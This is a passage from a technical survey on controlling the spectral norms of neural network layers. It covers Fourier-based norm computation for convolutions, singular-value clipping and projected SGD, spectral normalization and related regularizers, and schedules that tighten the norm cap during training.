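Setting τ = 1/3 would guarantee that no 3×3 convolution amplifies its input, but it would also force a single-pixel filter to shrink its input threefold. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019) make this objection in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, arguing that bounds based on R push layers towards unnecessarily low Lipschitz constants and so limit what the network can represent.

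### The exact norm by Fourier transform

Circular padding makes it possible to compute the operator norm exactly without building A. If the input is a wave of light and dark stripes, the convolution adds up shifted and weighted copies of it, and the sum is a wave of the same frequency with a different strength and position. Each frequency therefore has its own amplification factor.

A row of six pixels is enough to show this. The averaging filter (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) responds to the four possible frequencies as follows:

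| Wave | Response | Singular values |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 |
| Repeats every 6 pixels | 2/3 | 2/3, 2/3 |
| Repeats every 3 pixels | 0 | 0, 0 |
| Repeats every 2 pixels | −1/3 | 1/3 |

The two middle frequencies count twice because the sine and cosine waves at each one are separate inputs. The discrete Fourier transform of the filter gives all the responses at once, and their magnitudes are the singular values.

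Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, extended this to layers with many channels. At each frequency, the response is a small matrix with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. An n×n image has n² frequencies, and the singular values of A are those of all n² small matrices. The operator norm of A is its largest singular value.

With m input and m output channels, the method takes on the order of n²m²(m + log n) operations, compared with n⁶m³ for decomposing A directly. For 64 channels and an image 32 pixels square, that is about 290 million against 280 trillion, ignoring constant factors. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* uses the same split by frequency in a proof that bounds the singular values of a layer with random weights. The chance that the bound fails at any given frequency is small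 enough that the bounds hold at all frequencies together with probability at least 99%.

Most networks use zero padding, which changes the shape of waves as they pass through, and some layers have a stride of 2. Padding has little effect on the norm when the image is large. For an early layer of ResNet-18, Singla and Feizi give a norm of 6.01 under circular padding, while Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2024), in *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers*, give 5.99 for the layer as the network uses it. For the last convolution, whose grid is much smaller, the figures are 7.48 and 6.80. Ignoring the stride matters more. The first layer, with a stride of 2, has a norm of 8.2, but the calculation for stride 1 gives 15.92. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) proposes adjusting the circular values for layers without circular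 padding.

### Why the clipped filters no longer fit

Clipping the singular values of A at τ gives the nearest matrix with a spectral norm of at most τ. With circular padding, the clipped matrix is still a convolution, but its filters can be as large as the image.

The row of six pixels shows why. With τ = 1/2, clipping lowers the responses of 1 and 2/3 to 1/2 and leaves the others alone. The only filter with these new responses has six weights, (−0.056, 0.222, 0.194, 0.222, −0.056, −0.028), so no filter with three weights can produce them. Sedghi and colleagues cut the filter back to its original size by setting the extra weights to zero, which here leaves (0.222, 0.194, 0.222). Because the deleted weights were negative, removing them raises the response to a constant input to 0.639, above the cap. A second round of clipping and cutting brings it to 0.569 and a third to 0.535, so the norm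 approaches the cap without reaching it.

Repeating the two steps converges to a filter that satisfies both conditions, although not necessarily the nearest one. Sedghi and colleagues found that one round often brought the norm close to its target, and because the weights change slowly, they ran only one round every few training steps. That may be enough to improve accuracy, but a certificate requires a norm that is provably below the cap. Li and colleagues judged that the many rounds this takes would require too much computation for large networks, and built orthogonal convolutions instead.

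Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram (2024), in *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers*, trace the problem to the more general limitation that a convolution cannot have an arbitrary set of singular values. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) restates this limitation. For example, under circular padding with a single input or output channel, all but at most two of the singular values come in equal pairs, as in the table above. The obstacle to clipping in the six-pixel example is the size of the filter rather than this pairing, since clipping lowers both values in a pair equally.

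Sedghi and colleagues also compared the two kinds of clipping on a 32-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10. Clipping the full convolution every 100 steps reduced the error on unaltered images from 6.2% to 5.3%, with the best results at a cap of 0.5. Clipping R did equally well, with a best cap of 0.2. The two caps differ by a factor of 2.5, in line with the gap between the norms in ResNet-18. Clipping R was slower, possibly because a graphics processor can handle all the frequencies of the full convolution in parallel. When they clipped after every step, 10,000 batches took 14,490 seconds with R and 11,004 with the full convolution.

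However, CIFAR-10 images are small, and the number of frequencies grows with image area. On 224×224-pixel images, Singla and Feizi found that clipping the full convolution increased training time from 50 to 156 seconds per epoch (one pass through the training images).

### Faster estimates of the operator norm

Singla and Feizi avoid the dependence on image size by working only with the filter weights. Besides R, they arrange the weights into three other matrices. One has a single block of columns and k² blocks of rows, and the other two have k blocks of columns and k blocks of rows. They prove that k times the norm of any of the four matrices is an upper bound on the operator norm under circular padding, and they use the smallest of these bounds. The matrix that gives the smallest bound varies from layer to layer. For the first layer of ResNet-18, the four bounds range from 28.9 to 77.3.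 The method is less accurate for large filters. With random weights and 64 channels, the bound was 1.7 times the true norm for 3×3 filters and 2.55 times for 7×7 filters.

Another approach uses the structure that zero padding gives A. For a single channel and a one-dimensional signal, A is a *Toeplitz matrix*, which has the same value along each diagonal. For images, it has a nested version of this structure. The norm of such a matrix cannot exceed the largest response at any frequency, including frequencies that do not complete a whole number of cycles across the image. Araujo and colleagues used this theory in 2021 to derive a bound that is fast to compute. According to *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023), the bound is precise only for layers with a single input or output channel.

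Delattre and his co-authors returned to the small matrices at each frequency and found a faster way to compute their norms. *Gram iteration* replaces a matrix G by G*G, where G* is its conjugate transpose, and repeats. Each round squares the singular values, so the largest soon dwarfs the rest. The square root of the sum of the squared entries, followed by a further root to undo the squaring, then gives an estimate of the norm. For a matrix with singular values 3 and 1, the successive estimates are

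√(3² + 1²) = 3.16, (3⁴ + 1⁴)^(1/4) = 3.009, (3⁸ + 1⁸)^(1/8) = 3.00006.

Every estimate from Gram iteration is at least as large as the true norm, so stopping early is safe. Power iteration, the usual alternative, approaches the norm from below, so stopping it early can produce a bound that is too small. In Delattre and colleagues' comparison, Gram iteration converged to numerical precision in fewer than 12 rounds, while power iteration had not done so after 2,000. However, Gram iteration assumes circular padding and needs enough memory to hold a matrix for every frequency. A 2024 version handles zero padding, but the filter nearly doubles in width at each round.

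Grishina and colleagues improve on the four reshapings by leaving the weights as a four-dimensional array, indexed by output channel, input channel, row and column. They choose a unit vector for each dimension, multiply every weight by the matching entries of the four vectors and add up the results. The largest magnitude this sum can reach is the array's *tensor norm*. The operator norm lies between the tensor norm and k times the tensor norm, and this upper bound is never looser than Singla and Feizi's. The vectors must be complex because the responses to waves are complex numbers, and the bound can fail with real vectors. An iterative search finds the vectors, but it may miss the largest sum and make the computed bound too low, so Grishina and colleagues recommend several random starts.

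The table below compares the methods on ResNet-18. The middle column covers the network's 3×3 layers with stride 1, and the times are for training on CIFAR-100.

| Method | Estimate divided by true norm | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| No control of norms | – | 141.0 |
| Four reshapings | 1.12–1.56 | 143.7 |
| Tensor norm | 1.01–1.43 | 143.6 |
| Toeplitz bound | less accurate than the tensor norm | 242.5 |
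| Gram iteration | close to 1 for circular padding | out of memory |
| Fourier method | 1 for circular padding | out of memory |
| Direct clipping every 50 steps | close to 1 | 149.6 |

### Clipping without leaving the filter size

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues developed FastClip, the direct clipping method in the last row. It finds the input direction that the layer stretches most, using only the automatic differentiation built into training software, so it works with any padding or stride. It then adjusts the filter weights by gradient steps until the layer stretches that direction by exactly τ. The steps change only the existing weights, so the filters stay k×k. Because the same weights act at every position, each step also changes the other singular values, and convolutions need smaller steps than fully connected layers. In their measurements, the layers' norms ended up very close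 to the target, though the resulting filters are not the nearest allowed ones.

They tested it on CIFAR-10 with a cap of 1 and a version of ResNet-18 that halves the sum at each skip connection, so that a block of capped layers does not amplify its input. With batch normalization, robust accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack was 24.5%, barely above the 22.2% of an unclipped network, because the batch-normalization layers offset the caps. Without batch normalization, robust accuracy was 41.4% and clean accuracy was 92.1%. Some of that gain in robustness may come from removing batch normalization itself, since they do not report results for an unclipped network without it.

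Dividing the weights by ‖R‖ instead, again without batch normalization, gave 88.8% clean and 35.2% robust accuracy. That method shrinks all the singular values together, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using R. Its robust accuracy also varied by nearly 8 points between runs, so the advantage of controlling the true operator norm is uncertain.

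## Projecting weights onto the spectral-norm ball

After each training step, projected SGD clips the singular values of each weight matrix at τ, which gives the nearest matrix with spectral norm at most τ. W is the matrix being constrained, which is the reshaped filter matrix for the convolutions of Bietti and colleagues.

### The constrained problem

For a network with k layers, the training problem is to

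minimize J(W₁, …, Wₖ) subject to ‖Wₗ‖ ≤ τ for every layer l,

where J is the average loss on the training images. The biases have no cap, since they cancel when two outputs are compared.

The matrices with ‖W‖ ≤ τ form the *spectral-norm ball* of radius τ. This set is convex, meaning that any mixture of two allowed matrices is also allowed. If A and B are in the ball and t is between 0 and 1, the triangle inequality gives

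‖tA + (1 − t)B‖ ≤ t‖A‖ + (1 − t)‖B‖ ≤ τ.

Each layer has its own constraint, so the allowed set for the whole network is convex too. Capping the product of the norms would target the product bound more directly, but the allowed set would no longer be convex. Take two layers with a single weight each. The weights (4, ¼) and (¼, 4) both have a product of 1, but their midpoint, (2.125, 2.125), has a product of about 4.5. *Controlling the Complexity and Lipschitz Constant Improves Polynomial Nets* (Zhu, Latorre and colleagues, 2022) caps the norm of each matrix separately for a similar reason. It studies networks that multiply transformed copies of the input together, and projecting onto their joint complexity bound is a difficult non-convex problem.

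Pethick (2026), in *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model*, argues that the gated SwiGLU layers common in language models need caps on both the spectral norm and the row norms of their weight matrices. The matrices that satisfy both caps also form a convex set.

### The nearest allowed matrix

"Nearest" here refers to the *Frobenius distance*, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between entries. It is the ordinary Euclidean distance between two matrices written out as lists of numbers. For any matrix Z,

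‖W − Z‖F² = ‖W‖F² + ‖Z‖F² − 2⟨W, Z⟩,

where ⟨W, Z⟩ multiplies corresponding entries and adds up the results. The first two terms are the sums of the squared singular values of W and Z, because rotations and reflections do not change the Frobenius norm.

*Von Neumann's trace inequality* bounds the last term. With the singular values of both matrices listed from largest to smallest,

⟨W, Z⟩ ≤ σ₁(W)σ₁(Z) + σ₂(W)σ₂(Z) + … .

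In words, two matrices with given singular values overlap most when their singular directions coincide, largest with largest. Substituting this into the expansion and completing the squares gives

‖W − Z‖F² ≥ (σ₁(W) − σ₁(Z))² + (σ₂(W) − σ₂(Z))² + … .

If Z is in the ball, none of its singular values exceeds τ. Each term (σᵢ(W) − σᵢ(Z))² is therefore at least (σᵢ(W) − τ)² when σᵢ(W) > τ, and at least zero otherwise. So the squared Frobenius distance from W to any matrix in the ball is at least the sum of (σᵢ(W) − τ)² over the singular values of W that exceed τ.

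Clipping the singular values of W at τ gives the nearest matrix, in Frobenius norm, in the ball of matrices with spectral norm at most τ. If W = UΣVᵀ, the clipped matrix is P(W) = U min(Σ, τ)Vᵀ, where the minimum applies to each singular value. Its squared distance from W is the sum of (σᵢ(W) − τ)² over the singular values greater than τ. No other matrix in the ball is as close. If two different matrices were both nearest to W, their midpoint would also be in the ball, because the ball is convex, and it would be closer to W than either.

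The earlier matrix with rows (2, 1) and (−1, −2) has singular values 3 and 1. Clipping them at τ = 1 gives the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), at a distance of 2 from the original. Trimming the entries to at most 1 in magnitude instead gives the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1), whose spectral norm is 2, still above τ.

### One step of projected SGD

The algorithm of Bietti and colleagues repeats four operations for each layer:

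1. Compute the gradient G of the loss on a batch of images with respect to W.
2. Take the gradient step W̃ = W − ηG, where η is the learning rate.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition W̃ = UΣVᵀ.
4. Lower every singular value above τ to τ and multiply the three matrices back together.

For a convolution, the filters are converted into a matrix before the third operation and back into filters after the fourth. Bietti and colleagues also shrink τ as training proceeds.

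Suppose W has rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), so both singular values are at the cap of 1, and the gradient step adds the matrix with rows (0.1, 0.3) and (−0.3, −0.1). The result has rows (1.1, 0.3) and (−0.3, −1.1) and singular values 1.4 and 0.8. Clipping reduces the 1.4 to 1, giving the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.9). The projection cancels the part of the step that stretches one direction beyond the cap and keeps the part that shrinks the other. In general, a gradient step also rotates the singular directions, and clipping preserves that rotation.

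#### Momentum

Bietti and colleagues state the algorithm with a plain gradient step but train with momentum, which replaces the gradient with a running sum of past gradients. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, state their projected method for any optimizer, with the projection applied after the optimizer's usual update. They used it with Nesterov momentum and with AMSGrad, an adaptive method that scales the step for each weight separately.

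The projection changes the weights but not momentum's running sum of past gradients, which may keep pushing a matrix out of the ball after the gradient has reversed. With the common momentum factor of 0.9, a steady outward gradient of size 1 builds up a sum of 10. If the gradient then reverses to −1, the sum points inward only from the seventh step. Every step ends with a projection, so the cap still holds, but the matrix is slow to leave the boundary. Adaptive methods combined with clipping can also settle at a point that plain projected gradient descent would leave, because an adaptive step weights the matrix entries unequally, while clipping finds the nearest matrix when all entries count equally.

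#### The cost of the decomposition

The singular value decomposition of an m by n matrix, with m ≤ n, takes on the order of m²n operations. In the last two convolutions of a standard VGG-11, the reshaped filter matrix is 512 by 4,608, so m²n is about 1.2 billion. Applying one of these layers to a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images takes the same number of multiplications, because the images have shrunk to 2 by 2 pixels by then. The decomposition needs several times m²n operations, and many of them have to run one after another, which is inefficient on graphics processors.

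Projecting less often reduces computation. Zhu and colleagues project only every few steps. Between projections, the norm can exceed the cap by at most the sum of the spectral norms of the updates since the last projection. For example, ten updates with a norm of 0.01 each can raise a norm of 1 to at most 1.1. The finished network is guaranteed to satisfy the constraint only if training ends with a projection.

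Their projection also takes less computation than clipping because it uses a different norm. They cap the ℓ∞ operator norm, which is the largest sum of absolute values in any row, so they can project each row on its own without a decomposition. They also prove that a zero-padded convolution and its reshaped filter matrix have exactly the same ℓ∞ operator norm, provided the filter has an odd width and fits inside the image, whereas their spectral norms can differ by a factor of up to k for a k×k convolution.

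### What convergence theory guarantees

The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, so gradient methods can get stuck at points that are not global minima. Theory guarantees only that training approaches a *stationary point* of the constrained problem, where no small move within the allowed set reduces the loss to first order. The gradient can still be large at a stationary point on the boundary, provided the gradient step leads straight out of the ball.

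The usual measure of how far the weights θ are from being stationary is the *gradient mapping*,

M(θ) = (θ − P(θ − η∇J(θ))) / η,

which is the distance the weights move in one projected step, divided by the learning rate. Without a constraint it equals the gradient, and it is zero exactly at the stationary points.

Suppose J is smooth, in the sense that its gradient never changes by more than S times the change in the weights, and let η = 1/S. Let θ⁺ be the weights after one projected step. Smoothness limits how far the loss can lie above its linear approximation:

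J(θ⁺) ≤ J(θ) + ⟨∇J(θ), θ⁺ − θ⟩ + (S/2)‖θ⁺ − θ‖².

Because the ball is convex, the line from θ⁺ to the unprojected point makes an angle of at least 90° with the line from θ⁺ to θ. This implies that the middle term is at most −S‖θ⁺ − θ‖². The loss therefore falls by at least (S/2)‖θ⁺ − θ‖², which equals ‖M(θ)‖²/(2S). The loss cannot fall below its minimum J*, so adding up the decreases over K steps gives

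smallest ‖M‖² so far ≤ 2S(J(θ₀) − J*) / K.

For example, a classifier that guesses among ten classes has a loss of about 2.3. If S = 100, at least one of the first 10,000 steps has a gradient mapping no longer than √(2 × 100 × 2.3 / 10,000), or about 0.21. In *Broximal Gradient Descent*, Richtárik, Gruntkowska and Li (2026) prove the same bound for a related method that minimizes a linear approximation of the loss over the part of the allowed set near the current point.

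Training departs from these assumptions in several ways. Random batches make the gradient noisy. If the noise has bounded variance and the learning rate is small enough for the length of the run, standard results guarantee a slower rate, in expectation. A ReLU network has no finite S, because its gradient jumps when a unit switches on or off. With smooth activations and no biases, the caps ensure that a finite S exists by confining the weights to a bounded region, but S may be so large that the bound is of little use for a run of realistic length.

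Even an exact stationary point may be useless. In a network with at least two layers, no biases and activations that map zero to zero, setting every weight to zero makes every gradient zero. These weights lie inside every spectral-norm ball, but they give every class the same score.

Gouk and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on the function sin(x) + cos(19x)/5. With each layer's norm capped at 1, the networks failed to learn even the slow sine wave, although sin(x) has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The researchers suspect that the optimization caused the failure. Another possible cause is that ReLU networks with such tight caps cannot represent the wave well. Bietti and colleagues had similar trouble with image classifiers under a fixed cap.

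The *Frank–Wolfe method* avoids projections. It finds the matrix Z in the ball that minimizes ⟨G, Z⟩, where G is the gradient, and moves W part of the way towards Z. Because the ball is convex, the weights stay inside it. If G has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, von Neumann's inequality shows that Z = −τUVᵀ attains the minimum. The method therefore requires a decomposition of the gradient instead of the weights, unless it approximates UVᵀ, as the Muon optimizer does.

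### Rescaling the whole matrix

Other methods of controlling spectral norms are easy to mistake for this projection. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) compares many of them by their effect on the singular values. The table shows the result of applying six methods once to a matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 0.5, with a target norm of 1 where the method uses one. The last three methods have an adjustable strength, set here to 0.1, which is much larger than usual, to make the effect visible.

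| Method | New singular values | Distance moved | Guarantees a norm of at most 1? | Main cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | 1, 1, 0.5 | 2 | Yes | Full decomposition |
| Rescaling | 1, 0.33, 0.17 | 2.13 | Yes, if the norm is exact | Estimate of the norm |
| Spectral normalization | 1, 0.33, 0.17 | 2.13 | Yes, if the norm is exact | Estimate of the norm |
| Spectral penalty | 2.7, 1, 0.5 | 0.30 | No | Estimate of the norm |
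| Parseval update | 0.6, 1, 0.54 | 2.40 | No | Two matrix products |
| Weight decay | 2.7, 0.9, 0.45 | 0.32 | No | Almost nothing |

Gouk and colleagues divide W by ‖W‖/τ whenever its norm exceeds τ. They call the result the closest allowed matrix, which is correct if distance is measured by the spectral norm of the difference. But clipping is then equally close, and in the example both differences have a spectral norm of 2. Clipping, which leaves singular values below τ unchanged, is closer in Frobenius distance.

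This difference can change where training ends. Suppose the loss is half the squared Frobenius distance from W to a diagonal target with entries 3 and 1.5, and τ = 1. The best allowed matrix has diagonal entries 1 and 1, with a loss of 2.125, and training with clipping reaches it. If training with rescaling starts from that matrix with a learning rate of 0.1, the first gradient step produces entries 1.2 and 1.05, and dividing by 1.2 gives 1 and 0.875. Further steps shrink the second entry towards 0.5, where the loss is 2.5. At that point, the gradient step enlarges both entries in the same proportion, and rescaling cancels it. The convergence guarantee above does not apply to rescaling, because rescaling is not the Frobenius projection.

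For convolutions, however, rescaling has a large practical advantage. Multiplying the full convolution by a number is the same as multiplying its filters by that number, so the filters keep their size, whereas clipping the full convolution produces filters larger than the originals. Gouk and colleagues can therefore cap the operator norm of the full convolution. They estimate this norm by power iteration, passing a single image-sized array through the convolution and then through its transpose, which accounts for padding and stride. They treat batch normalization as another layer and scale down its learned factors γ if its largest amplification factor exceeds the cap.

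Power iteration approaches the norm from below, so the rescaled matrix can end up slightly above the cap. For the matrix with singular values 3 and 1, starting from the input (1, 0), the first estimate is 2.236 and one round improves it to 2.984. Dividing by 2.984 leaves a norm of 1.005. The vector converges slowly when the two largest singular values are close, but a mixture of their singular vectors then gives nearly the right norm.

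Rescaling shrinks every singular value, but it still improved the ordinary accuracy of a 19-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose from 88.39% to 88.98% without batch normalization, and from 90.45% to 93.25% with it.

### Spectral normalization

*Spectral normalization* divides a weight matrix W by its spectral norm ‖W‖ whenever the network computes with it. The stored W is unconstrained, and the gradient passes through the division. The resulting matrix has norm 1, and multiplying it by τ would give a norm of τ instead. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method for discriminators, which learn to tell real images from those made by the generator they train against.

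The method sets the spectral norm to the target even when the norm is already lower. With a target of 1, singular values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 become 1, 0.4 and 0.2, whereas clipping or rescaling would leave them unchanged. A layer's sensitivity therefore cannot fall below the target, even if that would reduce the training loss.

The gradient also behaves differently from that of projected SGD. If A is the gradient with respect to the normalized matrix W̄, the gradient with respect to the stored matrix is

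(A − ⟨A, W̄⟩u₁v₁ᵀ) / ‖W‖,

where u₁ and v₁ are the output and input directions of the largest singular value. Miyato and colleagues interpret the second term as an adaptive penalty that stops the layer from becoming too sensitive in one direction. The whole expression is perpendicular to W, since scaling W up or down does not affect the output. By Pythagoras' theorem, a plain gradient step can then only increase the Frobenius norm of the stored matrix. As that matrix grows, the division by ‖W‖ tends to make later steps smaller. Projected SGD has no hidden scale of this kind.

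One round of power iteration per update was enough in their experiments, because the weights change little at each step and the vector from the previous update is a good starting point. For a 512 by 4,608 matrix, a round takes about 4.7 million multiplications, compared with well over a billion for a singular value decomposition. During training on CIFAR-10, the norms of the normalized layers mostly stayed within 0.05 of 1, but those of two convolutions differed from 1 by more than 0.1 early on. These are norms of reshaped filter matrices, so the norms of the convolution operators may have been considerably larger.

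### Penalties, the Parseval update and weight decay

Yoshida and Miyato add the penalty (λ/2)‖W‖² for every layer. Its gradient is λσ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, so at each step the penalty multiplies the largest singular value by 1 − ηλ and does not directly affect the others. If several singular values are large, it shrinks whichever is currently the largest. They too need only one round of power iteration per step.

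With a penalty, the final norm depends on the training loss. At a stationary point, the penalty's inward pull λσ₁ balances the training loss's outward pull p along the same direction, so ‖W‖ = p/λ. With λ = 0.01, an outward pull of 0.03 produces a norm of 3, and a pull of 0.1 produces a norm of 10. A hard cap applies as much inward pull as each layer needs to stay within the limit τ. To hold every norm at τ, a penalty would need a separate λ for each layer, equal to p/τ, which is unknown before training.

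The *Parseval update* of Cisse and colleagues follows each gradient step with

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

Since WWᵀW = UΣ³Vᵀ, the update replaces each singular value σ with (1 + β)σ − βσ³. Values of 0 and 1 do not change, values between them rise, and values somewhat above 1 fall. The update is a single descent step on a penalty for rows that are not orthonormal, so it only approximates the constraint, and the next gradient step can undo it. It can also overshoot. With β = 0.1, a singular value of 3 becomes 0.6, as in the table, and a value of 5 becomes −7, which is a stretch by 7 with the direction reversed. The method therefore relies on small β and on weights that start close to orthonormal.

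Miyato and colleagues object that pushing all the singular values to 1 destroys the information in their relative sizes. A layer can no longer give one direction much less weight than another. The set of matrices with orthonormal rows is also not convex. The identity matrix and its negative both belong to it, but their average, the zero matrix, does not.

The two matrix products in the update take about 2m²n multiplications, which graphics processors handle far better than a decomposition. Cisse and colleagues reduce the computation for large layers by updating only a random subset of the rows. *Laplacian Networks* (2018) gives the size of this subset as 30% of the rows, which reduces the multiplications to about 9%, because their number grows with the square of the number of rows. Cisse and colleagues also compensate for overlapping patches by dividing the layer's output by √w for a one-dimensional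 filter of width w. This keeps the norm of the full convolution at or below 1 when the rows are exactly orthonormal.

*Weight decay*, the oldest of these methods and the one that takes the least compute, multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step. This shrinks all singular values in the same proportion, including those that were already small, and Yoshida and Miyato warn that a layer may lose useful information about its input as a result. With ordinary SGD, weight decay does not guarantee any particular norm, because a large gradient can outweigh the decay. Newhouse and colleagues point out that it does impose a strict limit when the optimizer bounds the spectral norm of every update, as Muon does.

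Bietti and colleagues compared several of these methods on ordinary accuracy, training VGG-11 on small subsets of CIFAR-10 with randomly flipped and cropped images:

| Method | 1,000 training images | 5,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 51.32% | 72.80% |
| Spectral penalty, power iteration | 54.64% | 74.03% |
| Spectral penalty, full decomposition | 53.44% | 74.53% |
| Clipping with a shrinking cap | 54.14% | 75.14% |

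Clipping consistently beat weight decay when the comparison was repeated on ten other random subsets. Clipping's lead over the penalties is small and disappears with 1,000 images, where the version of the penalty that takes less compute did best.

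## Shrinking the constraint radius during training

Bietti and colleagues start with a loose cap τ and tighten it during training because the loss "was hardly optimized" when τ was fixed. They found this technique, called *continuation*, important for good results.

### The schedule

At time t, measured in epochs, the cap on every layer is

τₜ = τ(1 + e^(−t/κ)).

Here τ is the limit that the constraint radius approaches but never reaches, and κ sets how quickly the radius shrinks. The exponential term equals 1 at the start, so the radius starts at 2τ. The excess over τ then shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every κ epochs.

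Bietti and colleagues set κ to 2 epochs when they wanted better accuracy from small datasets and to 50 when they wanted robustness. They describe the cap as reaching a constant after "a few epochs", which fits only κ = 2, where the cap is within 1% of τ after 10 epochs. With κ = 50, this takes 230 of the 300 epochs of training. The value of 50 is not a misprint, since the published code, which Bietti documents in *Regularization of deep networks using the RKHS norm*, has an example command for a robust network with τ = 0.8 and κ = 50.

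The table shows the cap over the course of training for those values. The third column gives the product bound for 11 layers divided by its final value, τ¹¹. The last column gives the learning rate, which Bietti and colleagues halved every 30 epochs.

| Epoch | Cap | Product bound ÷ τ¹¹ | Learning rate ÷ initial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 2,048 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.09 | 31 | 1/2 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 4.0 | 1/8 |
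| 150 | 0.84 | 1.7 | 1/32 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 1/512 |

If the cap applied to whole layers, the product bound would fall from 176 to 0.088. With caps on reshaped filter matrices, both figures can be up to 3⁸ times larger, but their ratio is the same. The cap stays above 1 until epoch 69, so it allows every layer to amplify its input for almost a quarter of the run.

At the end of training the cap is 0.802, which leaves the product bound 2.8% above τ¹¹. A certificate that assumed a cap of exactly τ would be slightly wrong unless the spectral norms were first clipped one last time at τ.

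### Why a tight cap may block early learning

Bietti and colleagues publish no numbers for the fixed cap and do not explain why it failed. It probably failed because signals and gradients shrink at every layer until they are too small for the network to learn from.

The size of the effect can be roughly estimated for a network that starts from *He initialization*, a common method that scales random initial weights so that signals keep about the same strength from one ReLU layer to the next. For a 3×3 convolution with many channels, and equal numbers of input and output channels, the singular values of the reshaped filter matrix then lie between about 0.94 and 1.89, with a root mean square of 1.41. Clipping at 0.8 sets them all to 0.8. A typical signal then leaves the layer with 0.8/1.41, or 57%, of its unclipped strength, and after eight such layers about 1% remains.

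Gradients shrink almost as much. The gradient for one layer's weights is proportional to the signal from the layers below and the error from the layers above, so it is multiplied by the gains of all the other layers. With seven of them at 57%, it falls to about 2% of its usual size. A first cap of 1.6 does far less damage because it clips only the largest singular values, and more than four fifths of the signal survives eight layers.

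When so little of the image reaches the output, the logits are nearly the same for every picture. The network can do little better than guess, and with ten classes the loss stays near ln 10, or about 2.3. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *LiST*, that a very small Lipschitz constant for the whole network keeps the logits small and so pushes the predicted probabilities towards uniform. *Learning Continually by Spectral Regularization*, which studies networks that must keep learning new tasks, also starts from the observation that the singular values at initialization affect how well a network trains early on.

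It is unclear why the same cap does so much less harm at the end of training than at the start. Random filters may use little of the amplification that the cap allows. With the reshaped matrix capped at 0.8, smooth 3×3 filters can still amplify a smooth image by up to 2.4. Training under a loose cap may give the filters time to become smooth, so that later clipping removes less that is useful. Nobody seems to have measured this in networks trained with the schedule.

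The scheduled runs finish with almost the same cap as the fixed one and still produce usable classifiers, so the failure was not simply due to a lack of good networks inside the ball. This suggests that the path of training matters, a possibility left open when Gouk and colleagues' capped networks failed to learn a sine wave. Theory offers little help in choosing a better path, as Luo and colleagues list how a network's Lipschitz constant evolves during training as an open problem.

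### The learning rate falls at the same time

In the robustness runs, the cap and the learning rate decline at similar rates. The cap's excess over τ halves every 34.7 epochs (κ ln 2), and the learning rate halves every 30. Over the whole run, the excess and the learning rate each fall several hundredfold, while their ratio varies by a factor of about four.

This arrangement is probably sensible, even if it was accidental. Clipping moves the weights regardless of the learning rate, but gradient steps can repair the damage only as fast as the learning rate allows. If the cap kept falling quickly after the learning rate had become tiny, the weights could not recover. In the small-data runs, with κ = 2, the cap instead settles long before the learning rate is first halved at epoch 40, and nearly all of the training takes place at the final cap.

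The overlap also makes the robustness runs hard to interpret. *Guiding Two-Layer Neural Network Lipschitzness via Gradient Descent Learning Rate Constraints* (2025) proves that a suitably decaying learning rate can, with high probability, keep the Lipschitz constant of a two-layer network bounded by itself, however long training lasts. The result covers plain gradient descent on shallow networks, so it doesn't directly apply to VGG-11. Still, some of the smoothness of a network trained with both schedules could come from the learning rate.

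### Continuation as a general method

Continuation, also known as the homotopy method, is an old technique for solving hard optimization problems. It starts with an easier version of the problem and changes it step by step into the hard one, using each solution as the starting point for the next. Interior-point methods for linear programming do this by adding a barrier that keeps the solution away from the edges of the allowed region, then weakening the barrier in stages.

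For spectral-norm constraints, the easier problem has the larger ball. The balls are nested, so every network allowed at a radius of 0.8 is also allowed at 1.6, and the lowest achievable loss cannot fall as the ball shrinks. Starting with a larger ball may therefore help training find a good network under the final cap, but it cannot reduce the lowest loss achievable under that cap.

Bietti and colleagues shrink the cap while the weights are still changing, whereas a textbook continuation method would solve each intermediate problem before moving to the next. And because the loss is not convex in the weights, a good network under a loose cap may lead to a poor one under a tight cap.

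### Raising the perturbation size instead

Much better evidence on schedules exists for adversarial training, where a larger perturbation size ε makes the problem harder. Those schedules start with a small ε and increase it during training.

In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, Liu et al. (2020) tracked networks over their first 2,000 updates on CIFAR-10. With a large ε, the early gradients were small and the weights stayed close to where they started, much as the explanation above predicts for a tight cap. They also proved that for a linear classifier and a large enough ε, it is optimal to set all the weights to zero, which gives every image the same scores.

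Raising ε linearly from zero reduced error, though unevenly. For a VGG network and a target of 8/255, clean error fell from 28.3% to 23.6%, but error under a 100-step PGD attack fell only from 56.2% to 55.9%. For ResNet-18, clean error hardly changed, while error under attack fell from 55.0% to 53.4%. Warming up the learning rate instead of ε did not bring similar benefits in tests on handwritten digits.

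*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) comes closer to the idea of continuation. Adversarial training with a large ε could not lower the loss enough from random weights, even on the training images, but it could when it started from weights trained with a smaller ε. So good weights existed for the large ε, but training from random weights did not reach them.

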